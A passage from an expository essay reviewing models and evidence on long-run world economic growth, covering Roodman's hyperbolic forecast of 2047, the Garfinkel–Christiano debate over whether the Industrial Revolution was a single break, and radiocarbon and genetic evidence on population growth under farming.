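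These results describe the fitted equation and assume that it holds forever. When B is positive and the economy is already large, only an extraordinary run of bad luck can keep a path from reaching infinity. The figure of 1 in 10^69 leaves out the vastly greater chance that the equation is wrong or has stopped applying. The 16-year range also leaves this out, because it measures how precisely the data determine the median date, given the equation and the choice of data.

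That choice matters a good deal, as Roodman's four versions show.

| Data used | B | Median date of infinity, from 2019 | Chance of never reaching infinity, from the first date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |
| From 1 million BC, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| From 10,000 BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 10,000 BC, one per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 1 in 6 billion |

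He preferred figures at ten-year intervals because yearly ones include booms and recessions that soon reverse, which could make growth seem less responsive to size than it is. That is a fair reason, but he called the preference mild, and using ten-year intervals brings the date forward by 26 years.

The probabilities in the last column are too uncertain to mean much. The 61% and 15% have standard errors of about 50 percentage points. Roodman's essay gives the last figure in the column as 1 in 100 million, which is roughly the standard error in the paper, not the estimate.

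The 98% in the first row implies that humanity was very unlikely to get this far. Of 99 simulated histories that began a million years ago, 98 never escaped decline. We may be the lucky case, since only people in a surviving world can study the question. But Roodman also pointed to a flaw in the model. In a Malthusian economy, the survivors of a disaster have more land each, so their numbers recover. The model's only variable is output, so it has no such recovery mechanism, which probably makes it less stable than the real economy was.

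Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the date at which the model reaches infinity. When Roodman divided the earliest figures by 2.7, and later ones by smaller factors, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. Multiplying by the same factors moved it to 2043. Recent data have a much larger effect. When he ended his series in 2000 rather than 2019, the median date was 2031, sixteen years earlier than with the full series. With De Long's series, which also ends in 2000, it was 2022.

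He also fitted the model to world population, which gave almost the same B as output, 0.56, but a median date of 2175, presumably because birth rates have fallen. Although the model fits total output well, it fits income per person badly, both for the world and for France, which he used to represent the richest economies. Income per person rose too suddenly for a rule of this kind. In those fits, a typical path that starts in 10,000 BC reaches infinity by about 6600 BC.

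### Predicting the next figure

Over the twelve thousand years, actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. This close match is partly to be expected, since Roodman had fitted the model to the same figures. For a stricter test, he took each date from 1600 to 2019, fitted the model only to earlier figures, and simulated paths starting from the last of those figures. He then checked where actual output at that date fell among the simulated values.

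The simulations for 1820 used data up to 1700. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in 95% of them. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the fast growth that came before. The four figures from 1990 onwards were all low compared with the simulations.

If the model is right, the fourteen percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and none should help predict the next. One result at the 95th percentile is not very surprising, because at least one of fourteen will be that high about half the time. Three in a row above the 90th percentile should happen only about 1% of the time.

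Runs like these count against the model's central assumption, that the economy's recent history does not help predict its growth once its size is known. Someone who had seen the high result for 1820 would have been right to expect another in 1870. Something other than size must have kept growth high for a century, and something else has kept it below the model's predictions since 1990. When Roodman formally tested the preferred fit, he found that neighbouring percentiles were more alike than chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.007). The percentiles passed a test for even spread, but he thought this might be only because there were so few of them.

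The same pattern appears in growth rates. The middle column of the next table shows the growth rates calculated by applying the preferred fit's estimates to output at the start of each period, leaving out the random pushes.

| Period | Yearly growth from the equation | Yearly growth in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
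| 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The equation gives too little growth from 1700 until the 1970s and too much since then. It spreads the acceleration over several centuries, when most of the acceleration took place between 1820 and 1960.

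Roodman accepted that the nineteenth century seems to have broken with the past. In the original 2020 abstract, he was more cautious and put the chance of a result as extreme as the nineteenth-century surge, in either direction, at about 1 in 10. That is about right for the 1820 figure alone but understates the evidence from all three figures.

### An economy that produces its own inputs

A single equation for output does not explain why growth should accelerate, so Roodman also studied a model whose inputs are labour, capital (such as machines and buildings), education and technology. Each year the economy uses part of its output to increase all of them.

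In his simplest example, the economy starts with one unit of each input and an output of 1. Over a generation, it invests enough to double every input. Doubling labour, capital and education is like building a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Technology has doubled too, and because both copies can use the same ideas, each produces twice as much, which brings output to 4.

The next generation has four times as much output to invest, so each input gains four units instead of one and rises from 2 to 6. Because the inputs have tripled, output rises by a factor of 3 × 3, from 4 to 36. The table shows one more generation and a case in which technology never improves.

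| Generation | Each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Without better technology, output doubles every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. When technology improves along with the other inputs, output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

The standard model of economic growth, developed by Robert Solow in the 1950s, avoids this by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, however rich the economy becomes. Its steady growth is therefore built in by assumption. Roodman showed that once output feeds back into every input, steady growth almost never happens, and the economy either accelerates towards infinity or shrinks away. In one simulation, he started technology, capital and education at 0.03117 and the economy exploded. When he started them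 at 0.03107, about 0.3% lower, it never took off.

As in Kremer's model, growth can accelerate even if research gets harder. In Roodman's example, the economy can explode as long as each 1% improvement in technology reduces the further improvement from a given research budget by less than about 9%. Estimates he adapted from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggest a reduction of about 3% in the United States from 1930 to 2015. But the acceleration also depends on higher output leading to more people, which no longer happens in rich countries.

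Roodman's last simulation added natural resources. They start plentiful and renew by 0.1% a year, but production uses them up in proportion to output. At first, the slow renewal brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then the booming economy consumes resources far faster than they recover. Because nothing in the model can fully replace them, output falls almost to zero.

The simulation shows that a model of accelerating growth need not end in infinity. It is not evidence that a collapse is likely, because Roodman chose the rates of renewal and depletion rather than estimating them from data. As resources run out, the people in his model also keep using them at the same rate, whereas real people would probably conserve them or look for substitutes. He hoped this made the scenario unrealistic.

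### What to make of a forecast of infinity

Output cannot become infinite, so the equation must fail at some point. It may have failed already, since the growth rate has not risen with the size of the economy for half a century. Roodman acknowledged this possibility, but noted that earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation. He thought it was too early to tell whether this slowdown was permanent or a pause of about a century.

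Roodman was more interested in the possibility that the equation is right about the direction of growth and wrong only at the extreme. He quoted Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argued in 2001 that infinities in a model do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition". In his equation, every improvement spreads around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to spread, and any delay prevents infinite output, though it might still allow enormous output. He considered AI the most plausible cause of such a rise.

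This reading is reasonable, but it gives no usable forecast of how large the economy will get. A simple curve through Roodman's data that goes to infinity in 2047 reaches $500 trillion in 2037, about seven times the output of 2019. By the start of 2046 it reaches $30.7 quadrillion, more than 400 times the 2019 level. The forecast depends almost entirely on when the curve stops being accurate, which cannot be determined from past data.

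Roodman's broadest conclusion was that the world economy is unstable in the long run, so output might spike, plunge or do both. He thought economists had paid too much attention to steady growth. The theoretical argument for instability is stronger than the empirical one. His single-variable model exaggerates instability because it has no way to recover from disasters, and the data include no lasting collapse in world output. The model with several inputs supports his conclusion better, as long as output feeds back into every input.

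Roodman reposted the paper in May 2026 with a rewritten abstract, but the data still end in 2019 and the median date is still 2047. The new abstract compares two ways of forecasting. An "inside view" uses the particular facts of the present, such as slowing population growth, and suggests that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. An "outside view" uses only how often and how much growth has changed in the past. He argued that the outside view should make forecasters less sure of the inside view without replacing it.

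Tom Davidson, who wrote Coefficient Giving's report on explosive growth, thought the model was too aggressive even as an outside view. It predicts growth from the size of the economy alone, without using recent growth rates. For 2019's output, it gives growth of about 7% a year, roughly twice the average of the previous two decades. Starting from such a high rate makes the time needed to reach 30% much shorter. The model's median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson built a version that starts from recent growth of 3.5% and keeps the tendency to accelerate, and its median date is about forty years later. He gave this version more weight than the original.

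The starting growth rate matters because, without random pushes, halving it doubles the time until output becomes infinite. With B at 0.55, that time is about 26 years at a starting rate of 7% and 52 years at 3.5%. The original model also implies that output should have grown by about three-quarters between 2019 and 2026, whereas growth of 3% a year would have raised it by less than a quarter.

Davidson's deeper objection applies to both versions. Growth accelerates in these models because higher output leads to more people, but in rich countries that link broke around 1880. He concluded that nobody should trust the models' forecasts unless AI can replace human workers and so restore the link. If he is right, the model may help show how growth would behave once such AI exists, but it cannot predict when it will be built.

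## The view that the Industrial Revolution was a single break

In Roodman's tests, output from 1820 to 1913 was far higher than earlier growth would suggest. One explanation is that the Industrial Revolution changed how growth works, so no rule fitted to farming societies could have predicted that output. Garfinkel argued for this in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which he described as part of a hobby project.

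He compared two accounts. In the first, which he called "stable dynamics", the same process has driven growth since farming began, and growth sped up mainly because there were more people to have ideas. In the second, a "phase transition", the process itself changed within a few centuries, because a barrier to growth was removed, the economy passed a tipping point or a new feedback loop started.

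Both accounts accept that growth rose enormously around the Industrial Revolution. They differ over the millennia before it, when growth should already have been accelerating if the same dynamics had applied throughout. Garfinkel found almost no evidence of this acceleration, but he did not claim to have shown that it didn't happen. His main conclusion was that we know very little about growth before industry.

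### Population growth before 1700

Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population estimates from 10,000 BC, but stopped in 1700:

growth rate = a · P^b

Here P is population, and b corresponds to Roodman's B, so b = 0 means exponential growth and b = 1 means strict hyperbolic growth. The confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. As Garfinkel added later figures one at a time, b remained statistically indistinguishable from zero until roughly 1750.

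He stopped in 1700 because any large, lasting rise in growth produces a positive b. Suppose population did not grow at all until 1700 and then grew by 2% a year. High population and fast growth would both occur in the modern period, so the regression would show a clear link between them, even though growth changed only once. Kremer's estimate of about 1 for the whole record is therefore consistent with either a single break or a long acceleration.

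The result counts more against Kremer than against Roodman. An interval that ends near 0.5 clearly excludes 1 but only just excludes Roodman's estimate of 0.55. The interval is also wide, and a few of Kremer's figures show why. Population grew by 0.034% a year just after 5000 BC, when there were 5 million people, and by 0.249% a year just after 1500, when there were 425 million. Those two periods imply a b of about 0.45. Replacing the later one with the two centuries after AD 1, when population started at 170 million and grew by 0.056% a year, reduces b to about 0.14.

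The result also depends on how much weight each period gets. When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, b was significantly above zero for most end dates, though still below 1. This was mostly due to the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without that period, b was again indistinguishable from zero for end dates up to about the Industrial Revolution. One reason to leave the period out is that it includes the start of farming, which may have been a separate break. But continuous acceleration predicts slow growth when the population is very small, so leaving the period out removes some of the evidence for that view.

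### How one wrong population figure changes the growth rate

Garfinkel put little weight on his own regression because the data are so poor. Growth rates over the first millennium AD show how much one bad figure matters. Kremer has 170 million people in AD 1 and 265 million in 1000, so population grew by a factor of 1.56. The doubling time is

1,000 × ln 2 / ln(265/170) ≈ 1,560 years

The table repeats the calculation with the AD 1 figure divided and multiplied by 1.5, leaving Kremer's other figures unchanged.

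| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1–1000 | Doubling time, AD 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 2,070 years | 820 years | 790 years |
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,560 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 18,000 years | 2,040 years |

An error of this size is quite possible, since Maddison's figure for AD 1 is 1.36 times Kremer's. It would barely change the average growth rate for the previous ten thousand years. But with 113 million people in AD 1, the growth rate more than doubled afterwards, while with 255 million, growth almost stopped for a thousand years. Even over the fifteen centuries to 1500, growth slows slightly with the higher figure instead of accelerating.

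Christiano raised this problem in his comments on Garfinkel's essay and provisionally accepted that it removed one of the main pieces of evidence for acceleration before industry. He still thought comparing long periods was the best test. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times, but the estimates show about a fortyfold rise. On those figures, growth must have sped up sometime before 1700.

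If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, however, the same reasoning gives about a hundredfold rise before AD 1. That is not far from fortyfold, given how uncertain the earliest figures are. The case for an old acceleration then depends heavily on the years from 1500 to 1700, which defenders of a break can count as its start.

### How farming economies differed from industrial ones

Bad data are no better at proving a break than at proving an acceleration. Garfinkel leaned towards a break mostly because farming and industrial economies seemed so different to him. He listed seven features of farming economies:

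- Agriculture made up most of the economy.
- Production and much of transport relied on energy from plants, whether people ate them, fed them to animals or burned them.
- Goods and news mostly travelled no faster than the wind or an animal could carry them.
- Nearly everyone was poor, uneducated and largely unfree.
- Many modern financial, legal and political institutions did not exist.
- Hatred of commerce was much more common, and so was disbelief in progress.
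- Scientific research and development played almost no part in growth.

The energy constraint is the easiest to connect to growth. An economy that runs on plants needs more land to get more power, and a water wheel can only drive machinery next to it. Coal, and later electricity, largely removed these limits. But coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, as Garfinkel acknowledged, so it cannot explain why growth rose between 1500 and 1800.

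Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely. If seven things affect growth and each changes at a different time, growth should rise gradually. Garfinkel replied that economic historians generally believe these things did change within the same few centuries, and that some of the changes probably caused others. He admitted that the explanations for this were never fully satisfying. The list makes a break plausible, but the claim that everything changed together needs separate evidence.

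Garfinkel also argued from differences between countries. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, so bad institutions can hold growth back for decades, whatever a country's size. Before industry, every country may have faced such barriers. Britain industrialised first, although China was similarly advanced and had roughly thirty times as many people, which is odd if population was the main cause.

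Christiano did not find this very odd, because over thousands of years a gap of a few centuries between Europe and China could easily be chance. He thought China might well have industrialised later on its own. Garfinkel replied that almost all economic historians agree China was not close to an industrial revolution. Both could be right, since a country far from industrialising in 1800 might still have done so by 2300.

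### A technology that needs no land

Roodman complained that he knew of no compact theory in which growth stays steady for a long time and then jumps. But economists have built models in which a farming economy becomes an industrial one without any outside event. One of the best known is in Hansen and Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (1998).

1. People can make the same good in two ways. Farms need land, labour and capital, while factories need only labour and capital:

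   farm output = A_M · K^0.1 · N^0.6 · L^0.3

   factory output = A_S · K^0.4 · N^0.6

   K is capital, N is labour and L is land. A_M and A_S are the productivity of each method.
2. The supply of land is fixed. If farms double their labour and capital, output rises by only 62%, but if factories do so, output doubles.
3. Both methods improve at constant rates. At first factories are too unproductive to be worth opening, so everyone farms. Population grows as fast as output, and wages stay the same.
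4. A factory is profitable only if its productivity is high enough to cover its costs:

   A_S > (r/0.4)^0.4 · (w/0.6)^0.6

Here w is the wage and r is the cost of renting capital. Both stay constant in the farming economy, so the right-hand side does too. A_S keeps rising, so it must eventually exceed the right-hand side. Labour and capital then move into factories. Population growth no longer lowers income by making land scarce, so living standards start to rise.

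In Hansen and Prescott's model, the transition starts when factories become productive enough to compete with farms at existing wages. Three generations (105 years) later, less than 1% of labour and capital is still in farming in their simulation. Before the transition, population grows by about 0.3% a year and income per person doesn't rise. Long afterwards, income per person grows by about 2% a year and population is constant.

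The model explains how a technology could improve steadily for centuries without visible effect and then transform the economy, but not why the technology was improving. In the simulation, factory productivity rises by about 1.2% a year even when there are no factories. At that rate, it would have grown more than twenty-billion-fold in the two thousand years before the first factory opened. Improvement must have been much slower for most of history, and the model leaves out whatever sped it up.

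Hanson's growth modes have the same weakness, because the fast mode also exists long before anyone could notice it. Roodman remarked that, taken literally, Hanson's formula means the seeds of every economic revolution already existed 2 million years ago. Hansen and Prescott at least give a condition for when the new method takes over.

Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020) have since tested the model against English history in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, applying it in 25-year periods to Gregory Clark's data for 1245 to 1845. They chose the factory productivity figures so that factories would first open in 1745, so the model did not predict that date. In that first period, factories employ 12% of labour and 31% of capital. By 1895, both shares are above 95%.

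When it allows for plague, the simulation follows income per person fairly closely. It does worse on population, which grew faster after the plague years than the model allows, especially after 1750. Hansen and colleagues tried adding more plagues, but then the simulated population fell to as little as a third of the actual figure between 1550 and 1750. They concluded that something besides plague and Malthusian forces was affecting population in those two centuries, which is a difficulty for a model in which nothing changes until the first factory opens.

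They also argued that farm productivity peaked in the fifteenth century and then stagnated for three hundred years, which gave factories time to catch up. But when they reran the simulation with farm productivity continuing to grow, factories still opened in 1745. Better farming led to a larger population, which pushed wages back down and left factories just as attractive. In this model, the start date of industry depended almost entirely on how fast factory technology was improving, and little on medieval farming.

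### When education starts to pay

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, tried to explain technological progress itself. Their model has only one way of producing goods, and the break comes from parents' decisions about how many children to have and how much to educate them.

1. Parents first have to feed themselves. When they are poor, any increase in income gives them more time for raising children, so population grows and income per person falls back.
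2. Education pays only when technology is changing quickly. If farming methods never change, children can learn everything they need by watching their parents. If methods change quickly, what parents know becomes less useful, and schooling helps children adapt. Below a certain rate of progress, parents therefore provide no education at all.
3. Technology improves faster when there are more people and when people are better educated.
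4. At first population is small, progress is slow and nobody is educated. Income per person stays the same, but population grows slowly, so progress gradually speeds up.
5. Eventually population is large enough for progress to pass the rate at which education pays. Educated children then improve technology faster, which makes education more valuable for the next generation. The old, stagnant state is no longer stable, and the economy moves to a much higher rate of progress.
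6. Higher incomes at first lead to more children, so population growth rises. As education becomes more valuable, parents have fewer children and spend more time on each. Population growth falls while income keeps rising.

The transition starts when population reaches a certain size. English data on schooling and births fit the later steps fairly well. People born in 1801–1805 averaged 2.3 years of school, and those born in 1897–1906 averaged 9.1. Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell from 153.6 a year in the 1870s to 109.0 in 1901–1910. But most of the rise in schooling came after growth had sped up, so education probably explains more about why growth lasted than about why it began.

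Galor and Weil's model supports both a sharp break and an older acceleration. Like Kremer, they assume that more people produce faster progress, so growth speeds up slowly for thousands of years before it jumps. Even clear proof of a break around 1800 would therefore not show that growth had been steady before then. Evidence that incomes stagnated before industry does not show this either, because stagnation follows from any model in which land is limited and the population grows when people are better off. Ashraf and Galor pointed out that Kremer's model, Hansen and Prescott's, and Galor and Weil's all share those features.

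The role of population is an assumption. Galor and Weil acknowledged that if the value of education rose with the level of technology instead of its rate of change, the same break could happen with a constant population. Chance could also matter in their model. At intermediate population sizes, an economy can remain either stagnant or modern, and a random shock could push it from one to the other. They did not pursue this possibility, but it would fit Garfinkel's view that the time and place of the Industrial Revolution depended on much more than population.

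### Christiano's objections

Christiano thought Garfinkel's essay had weakened the evidence for acceleration but gave little reason to prefer a break. He took the alternative to be Hanson's three exponentials with random variation added, and compared this with Roodman's model.

His first objection was that the three exponentials have more parameters, or adjustable numbers. A flexible model can fit almost any history, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Even if someone considers the two kinds of model equally likely at the start, the more flexible one's probability is spread over many more versions. Each version therefore starts out less likely and must fit the data much better to come out ahead.

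This argument works well against Hanson's preferred formula, which has eight adjustable numbers. It is weaker against a single break, which needs only four or five: a starting level, two growth rates, a date and perhaps a length for the transition. A simple hyperbola needs two or three, so the difference is small, and historical evidence could outweigh it.

The second objection is harder to answer. The best data cover the centuries after 1500, when growth sped up more than once. In Maddison's figures, the growth rate rose nearly threefold after 1820 and another fivefold by 1950–1973. Christiano said that three exponentials fitted this period "terribly". He also thought people took the idea of separate revolutions seriously mainly because of a folk sense that they had happened. That seemed to him no better than the guesswork Garfinkel rejected in the population data.

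Garfinkel replied that a phase transition could take a few hundred years and need not follow Hanson's formula or any other simple curve. He added that maize and potatoes from the Americas let Europe and China feed many more people, a one-off event that may hide the underlying pattern.

That makes a break compatible with the data after 1500, but it also makes the idea less useful. By De Long's estimates without the allowance for new goods, world output grew about 25-fold between 1500 and 1950. If all of that growth belongs to one transition whose shape the theory doesn't specify, the theory predicts little about growth during those centuries. Christiano similarly complained that adding unpredictable revolutions to a model brings it closer to the claim that growth sometimes speeds up and might do so again.

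He also suggested how gradual growth could look sudden. If a small part of the world grows steadily faster than the rest, it has little effect on the total at first. By the time it is large enough to matter, it is already growing much faster, and world growth appears to jump. In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes said that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. A visible break in world output can therefore come long after the changes that caused it.

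### What would count as a good fit

Roodman's criticism was more about method. He noted that Garfinkel's essay sometimes used "hyperbolic" for a growth rate strictly proportional to size (B = 1) and sometimes for any B above zero, so readers could easily mistake evidence against the strict version for evidence against acceleration in general. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism" and explained that he had started with B = 1 and only partly revised the essay.

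Roodman's other point was that nobody can say how well a curve fits without saying what kind of errors to expect. Suppose the claim is that

population at time t = f(t) + e

where f is some curve and e is the error. If e can be anything, every curve fits, and Roodman joked that f could be the Manhattan skyline. A claim of fit therefore needs an assumption about the errors, such as the one Kremer checked, that they are unrelated to each other.

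Garfinkel accepted this too, and stated a test he had not spelled out before. If growth was hyperbolic, the estimate of b should not be significantly below 0.5, given perfect data for 5000 BC to 1700 and a sensible model of random variation. His own regression assumed normally distributed errors, and he acknowledged that Roodman's method might give a different answer. But he doubted that the difference would matter much, because a result that appears only with one kind of error model is weak evidence when the data are so bad.

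They disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. Garfinkel mainly wanted to know whether Kremer's theory explained the Industrial Revolution. He thought nearly all the useful evidence on that question came from before the Revolution, since every theory is designed to account for the growth that followed. Roodman wanted to forecast, and it makes no sense to discard the best data when forecasting. He also pointed out that the theory connecting people and ideas was developed partly to explain modern economies, so modern data can test it too.

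By the end, they held similar views of the history. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes, and even that all the episodes were in the past. Garfinkel said his views were not very firm and that a break and a noisy acceleration were at least comparably plausible. He still gave more weight to what historians say about how economies changed, while Christiano and Roodman gave more weight to simple models.

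### How much it changes the forecast

If the Industrial Revolution was a single break, the date at which Roodman's curve reaches infinity has no special meaning. Growth could stay near its present rate. It could also fall if most of the important inventions have already been made, as one commenter suggested. Neither Hansen and Prescott's model nor Galor and Weil's includes another jump. Garfinkel concluded that we have less reason to expect explosive growth than the hyperbolic view suggests.

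Still, he thought that if growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, the odds of at least one more jump should be above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions. That estimate has no deadline, so it is much weaker than a forecast of a jump this century. Hanson's version is bolder because it assumes the jumps follow a regular pattern. Cold Takes judged its implications "qualitatively pretty similar" to those of continuous acceleration, since both lead to dramatic growth this century.

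Christiano said his reading of history was "maybe, maybe not", and that nothing in the essay would change it much. In an earlier post, *Hyperbolic growth*, he had sketched a future in which a 20-year doubling ends in 2025 and the next takes ten years (average growth of about 7% a year), then five, then two. He had little idea whether this would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, but considered renewed acceleration the best single guess.

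Part of the remaining disagreement is about how to measure time. Christiano expects growth to change after a certain number of doublings, but Garfinkel's regressions, as another commenter read them, give every year equal weight. The period before 1820 contains 98% of the time since 10,000 BC but less than 60% of the doublings in world output, so the long stretch without clear acceleration counts for much less on Christiano's measure.

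Suppose jumps in growth happen at random, and there have been two in the last 12,000 years, farming and the Industrial Revolution. If the chance of a jump is the same every year, the probability of another within a century is less than 2%. If the chance is the same for every doubling of output, and output keeps growing at 3% a year, the probability is about 42%. Counting only the Industrial Revolution lowers these figures to about 0.8% and 24%. One or two events are far too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the result depends much more on whether the chance is constant per year or per doubling than on whether farming counts as a break.

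## Whether farming made the human economy grow faster

Hanson's forecast relies on the claim that farming sped up growth about 250-fold, and Garfinkel counted farming as one of two past jumps in growth when he put the odds of another above 50%. Farming certainly let far more people live on the same land, but it is much less clear that it made the population, and so total output, grow faster for more than a few centuries at a time.

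Newberry very roughly puts typical density at 0.1 people per square kilometre among foragers and 0.6 among farmers. If farming lets a valley feed six times as many people, and the population grows by 1% a year, the valley fills up in 180 years. It then has six times as many people, but growth returns to its old rate. In *The Invisible Cliff*, Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014) modelled farmers settling new land and found a similar Malthusian pattern, with steady growth while food was in surplus and then a sudden stop.

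World totals make it hard to tell a higher level from a higher growth rate, because farming reached different regions thousands of years apart. If each region's population rose sixfold after farming arrived, and these rises were spread over 8,000 years, the world total would seem to grow steadily, doubling about every 3,100 years, even if no region grew for more than two centuries. But those rises would account for only 2.6 of the nearly eight doublings in Kremer's figures between 10,000 BC and 1800. Something, such as better crops or irrigation, must have kept raising the limit on population after people took up farming.

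### How researchers turn radiocarbon dates into population curves

Growth rates for single regions are more informative here than world totals, and most of them come from radiocarbon dates.

1. Living things absorb carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die. The amount left in a piece of charcoal or bone shows roughly how old it is.
2. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so researchers use a calibration curve to convert each measurement into a range of possible calendar dates.
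3. They add up these ranges for all the samples from a region. The total is high for periods that left a lot of dated material.
4. They adjust for the fact that older material has had longer to rot or wash away.
5. They assume that more people leave more remains, and treat the result as a curve of relative population. On a logarithmic scale, its slope is the growth rate.

Newberry warned that the amount of material people leave behind depends on many things besides their number. A settled village leaves different rubbish from a moving camp. The curve would overstate growth if farmers left more datable material per person, and understate it if archaeologists took the same few samples from every site, however large.

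Uneven sampling is another problem. In the central Mediterranean, archaeologists use radiocarbon less systematically for later periods, so the curve becomes hard to interpret after about 2,850 years ago, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*. Rising seas may also have destroyed early coastal sites. Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, suggested this as one reason the population of coastal Peru seems to have grown slowly for ten thousand years.

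### The same growth rate for farmers and foragers

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used 7,900 radiocarbon dates to estimate how fast the population of foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, it grew by 0.041% a year, with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. A published curve for Europe, where people were farming or taking it up, gave the same growth rate within the margin of error.

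Under the formula used to correct for lost material, remains from 6,000 years ago are about 2.4 times as likely to have survived as remains from 13,000 years ago. The correction changes the growth rate only modestly; without it, the rate is 0.053%.

The table sets these rates beside the usual ones.

| Population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers in Hanson's CES model | 0.0003% | 224,000 years |
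| Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado | 0.041% | 1,700 years |
| The same, without the correction | 0.053% | 1,300 years |
| North America, 13,000 to 800 years ago | 0.05% (standard error 0.03) | 1,400 years |
| World total in HYDE, 12,000 to 2,000 years ago | 0.043% | 1,600 years |
| Farmers in Hanson's CES model | 0.076% | 909 years |
| Farmers in Newberry's summary | 0.1% | 690 years |

The forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew at more than half of Hanson's farming rate and over a hundred times his foraging rate. Newberry's 0.1% growth rate covers everyone alive between 10,000 BC and 1750, including foragers, so it does not isolate farming's contribution.

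Zahid and colleagues took the match with HYDE as an independent check on their method. HYDE doesn't use radiocarbon dates, but its early figures are so uncertain that the close agreement could easily be luck.

The comparison also covers only farmers and foragers of the same period, after the Ice Age had begun to end. Growth cannot have been this fast for long before then. Zahid and colleagues started from about a billion people in 1800 and, going back at 0.04% a year, reached a population of a few individuals around 50,000 years ago. Growth therefore probably sped up, but among foragers as well as farmers. Zahid's team suspected a common cause, such as the global climate, which became warmer, wetter and much more stable about 11,700 years ago. Australia's foragers also grew in number in the early part of this period, when food became more abundant, according to *Holocene Demographic Changes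 and the Emergence of Complex Societies in Prehistoric Australia*.

Farming may have mattered more for how long growth could continue than for how fast it was. The population curve for Wyoming and Colorado levels off about 6,000 years ago and then declines, although people may just have moved away. By contrast, in Kremer's figures, world population doubled about every 830 years between 3000 BC and AD 1. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (2024) concludes that farming's potential for explosive growth is hard to detect until several thousand years after farming began.

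### Genetic evidence for a speed-up

Mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, gives a different kind of evidence. Mutations build up in it over time, so geneticists can estimate when two people's maternal lines separated. When a population is growing, fewer lines die out, and many of the surviving branches therefore date from that time.

In 2011, Gignoux, Henn and Mountain used this method on people from Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. They concluded that farming "facilitated a fivefold increase in population growth" compared with earlier expansions of foragers. Hawks (2011) described some of the details in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions*. In West Africa, the three researchers found rapid growth from about 4,600 years ago, close to when archaeologists think farming began there, though the uncertainty range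 was 3,000 to 10,000 years ago. Maternal lines typical of southern African foragers showed no growth for 20,000 years.

The fivefold figure compares farmers' growth with foragers' growth during earlier periods of expansion, not with foragers' long-run average, so it gives little support to a 250-fold jump.

Hawks found the African results persuasive but doubted the European ones. The sample had only 425 people in total, and later migrants had replaced much of Europe's maternal ancestry. Maternal lines common in Europe today may therefore reflect growth that took place in western Asia.

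Larger genetic samples have not confirmed the result. Miller, Manica and Amos (2018), in *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, studied more than 1,700 people from twenty populations and found no change in population size that matched the start of farming. Most of the changes they found were much older. But they accepted the archaeological evidence that farming had greatly increased the population, so their result may show mainly how little this method can detect.

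Other studies also place much of the growth before farming. *Autosomal Resequence Data Reveal Late Stone Age Signals of Population Expansion*, which used DNA from the cell nucleus, finds that both foragers and farmers in sub-Saharan Africa began to grow in number between 50,000 years ago and the end of the Ice Age. A 2012 study by Zheng and colleagues, discussed in Discover's *Most mtDNA lineages expanded before the Neolithic?*, found that African populations grew fivefold between about 15,000 and 11,000 years ago and twofold between 5,000 and 4,000 years ago. Those figures imply a doubling every 1,700 years before farming and every 1,000 years after. Discover's writer was sceptical, because other evidence points to a massive expansion of farmers across southern and eastern Africa.

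There is better evidence from South America that farming sped up growth. Perez (2017), in *Domestication and Human Demographic History in South America*, combined radiocarbon dates with mitochondrial DNA and found earlier and faster population growth in the south-central Andes, where people domesticated plants and animals, than in Patagonia. The two regions differ in many other ways, but both kinds of data show the same pattern.

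### Why more births need not mean faster growth

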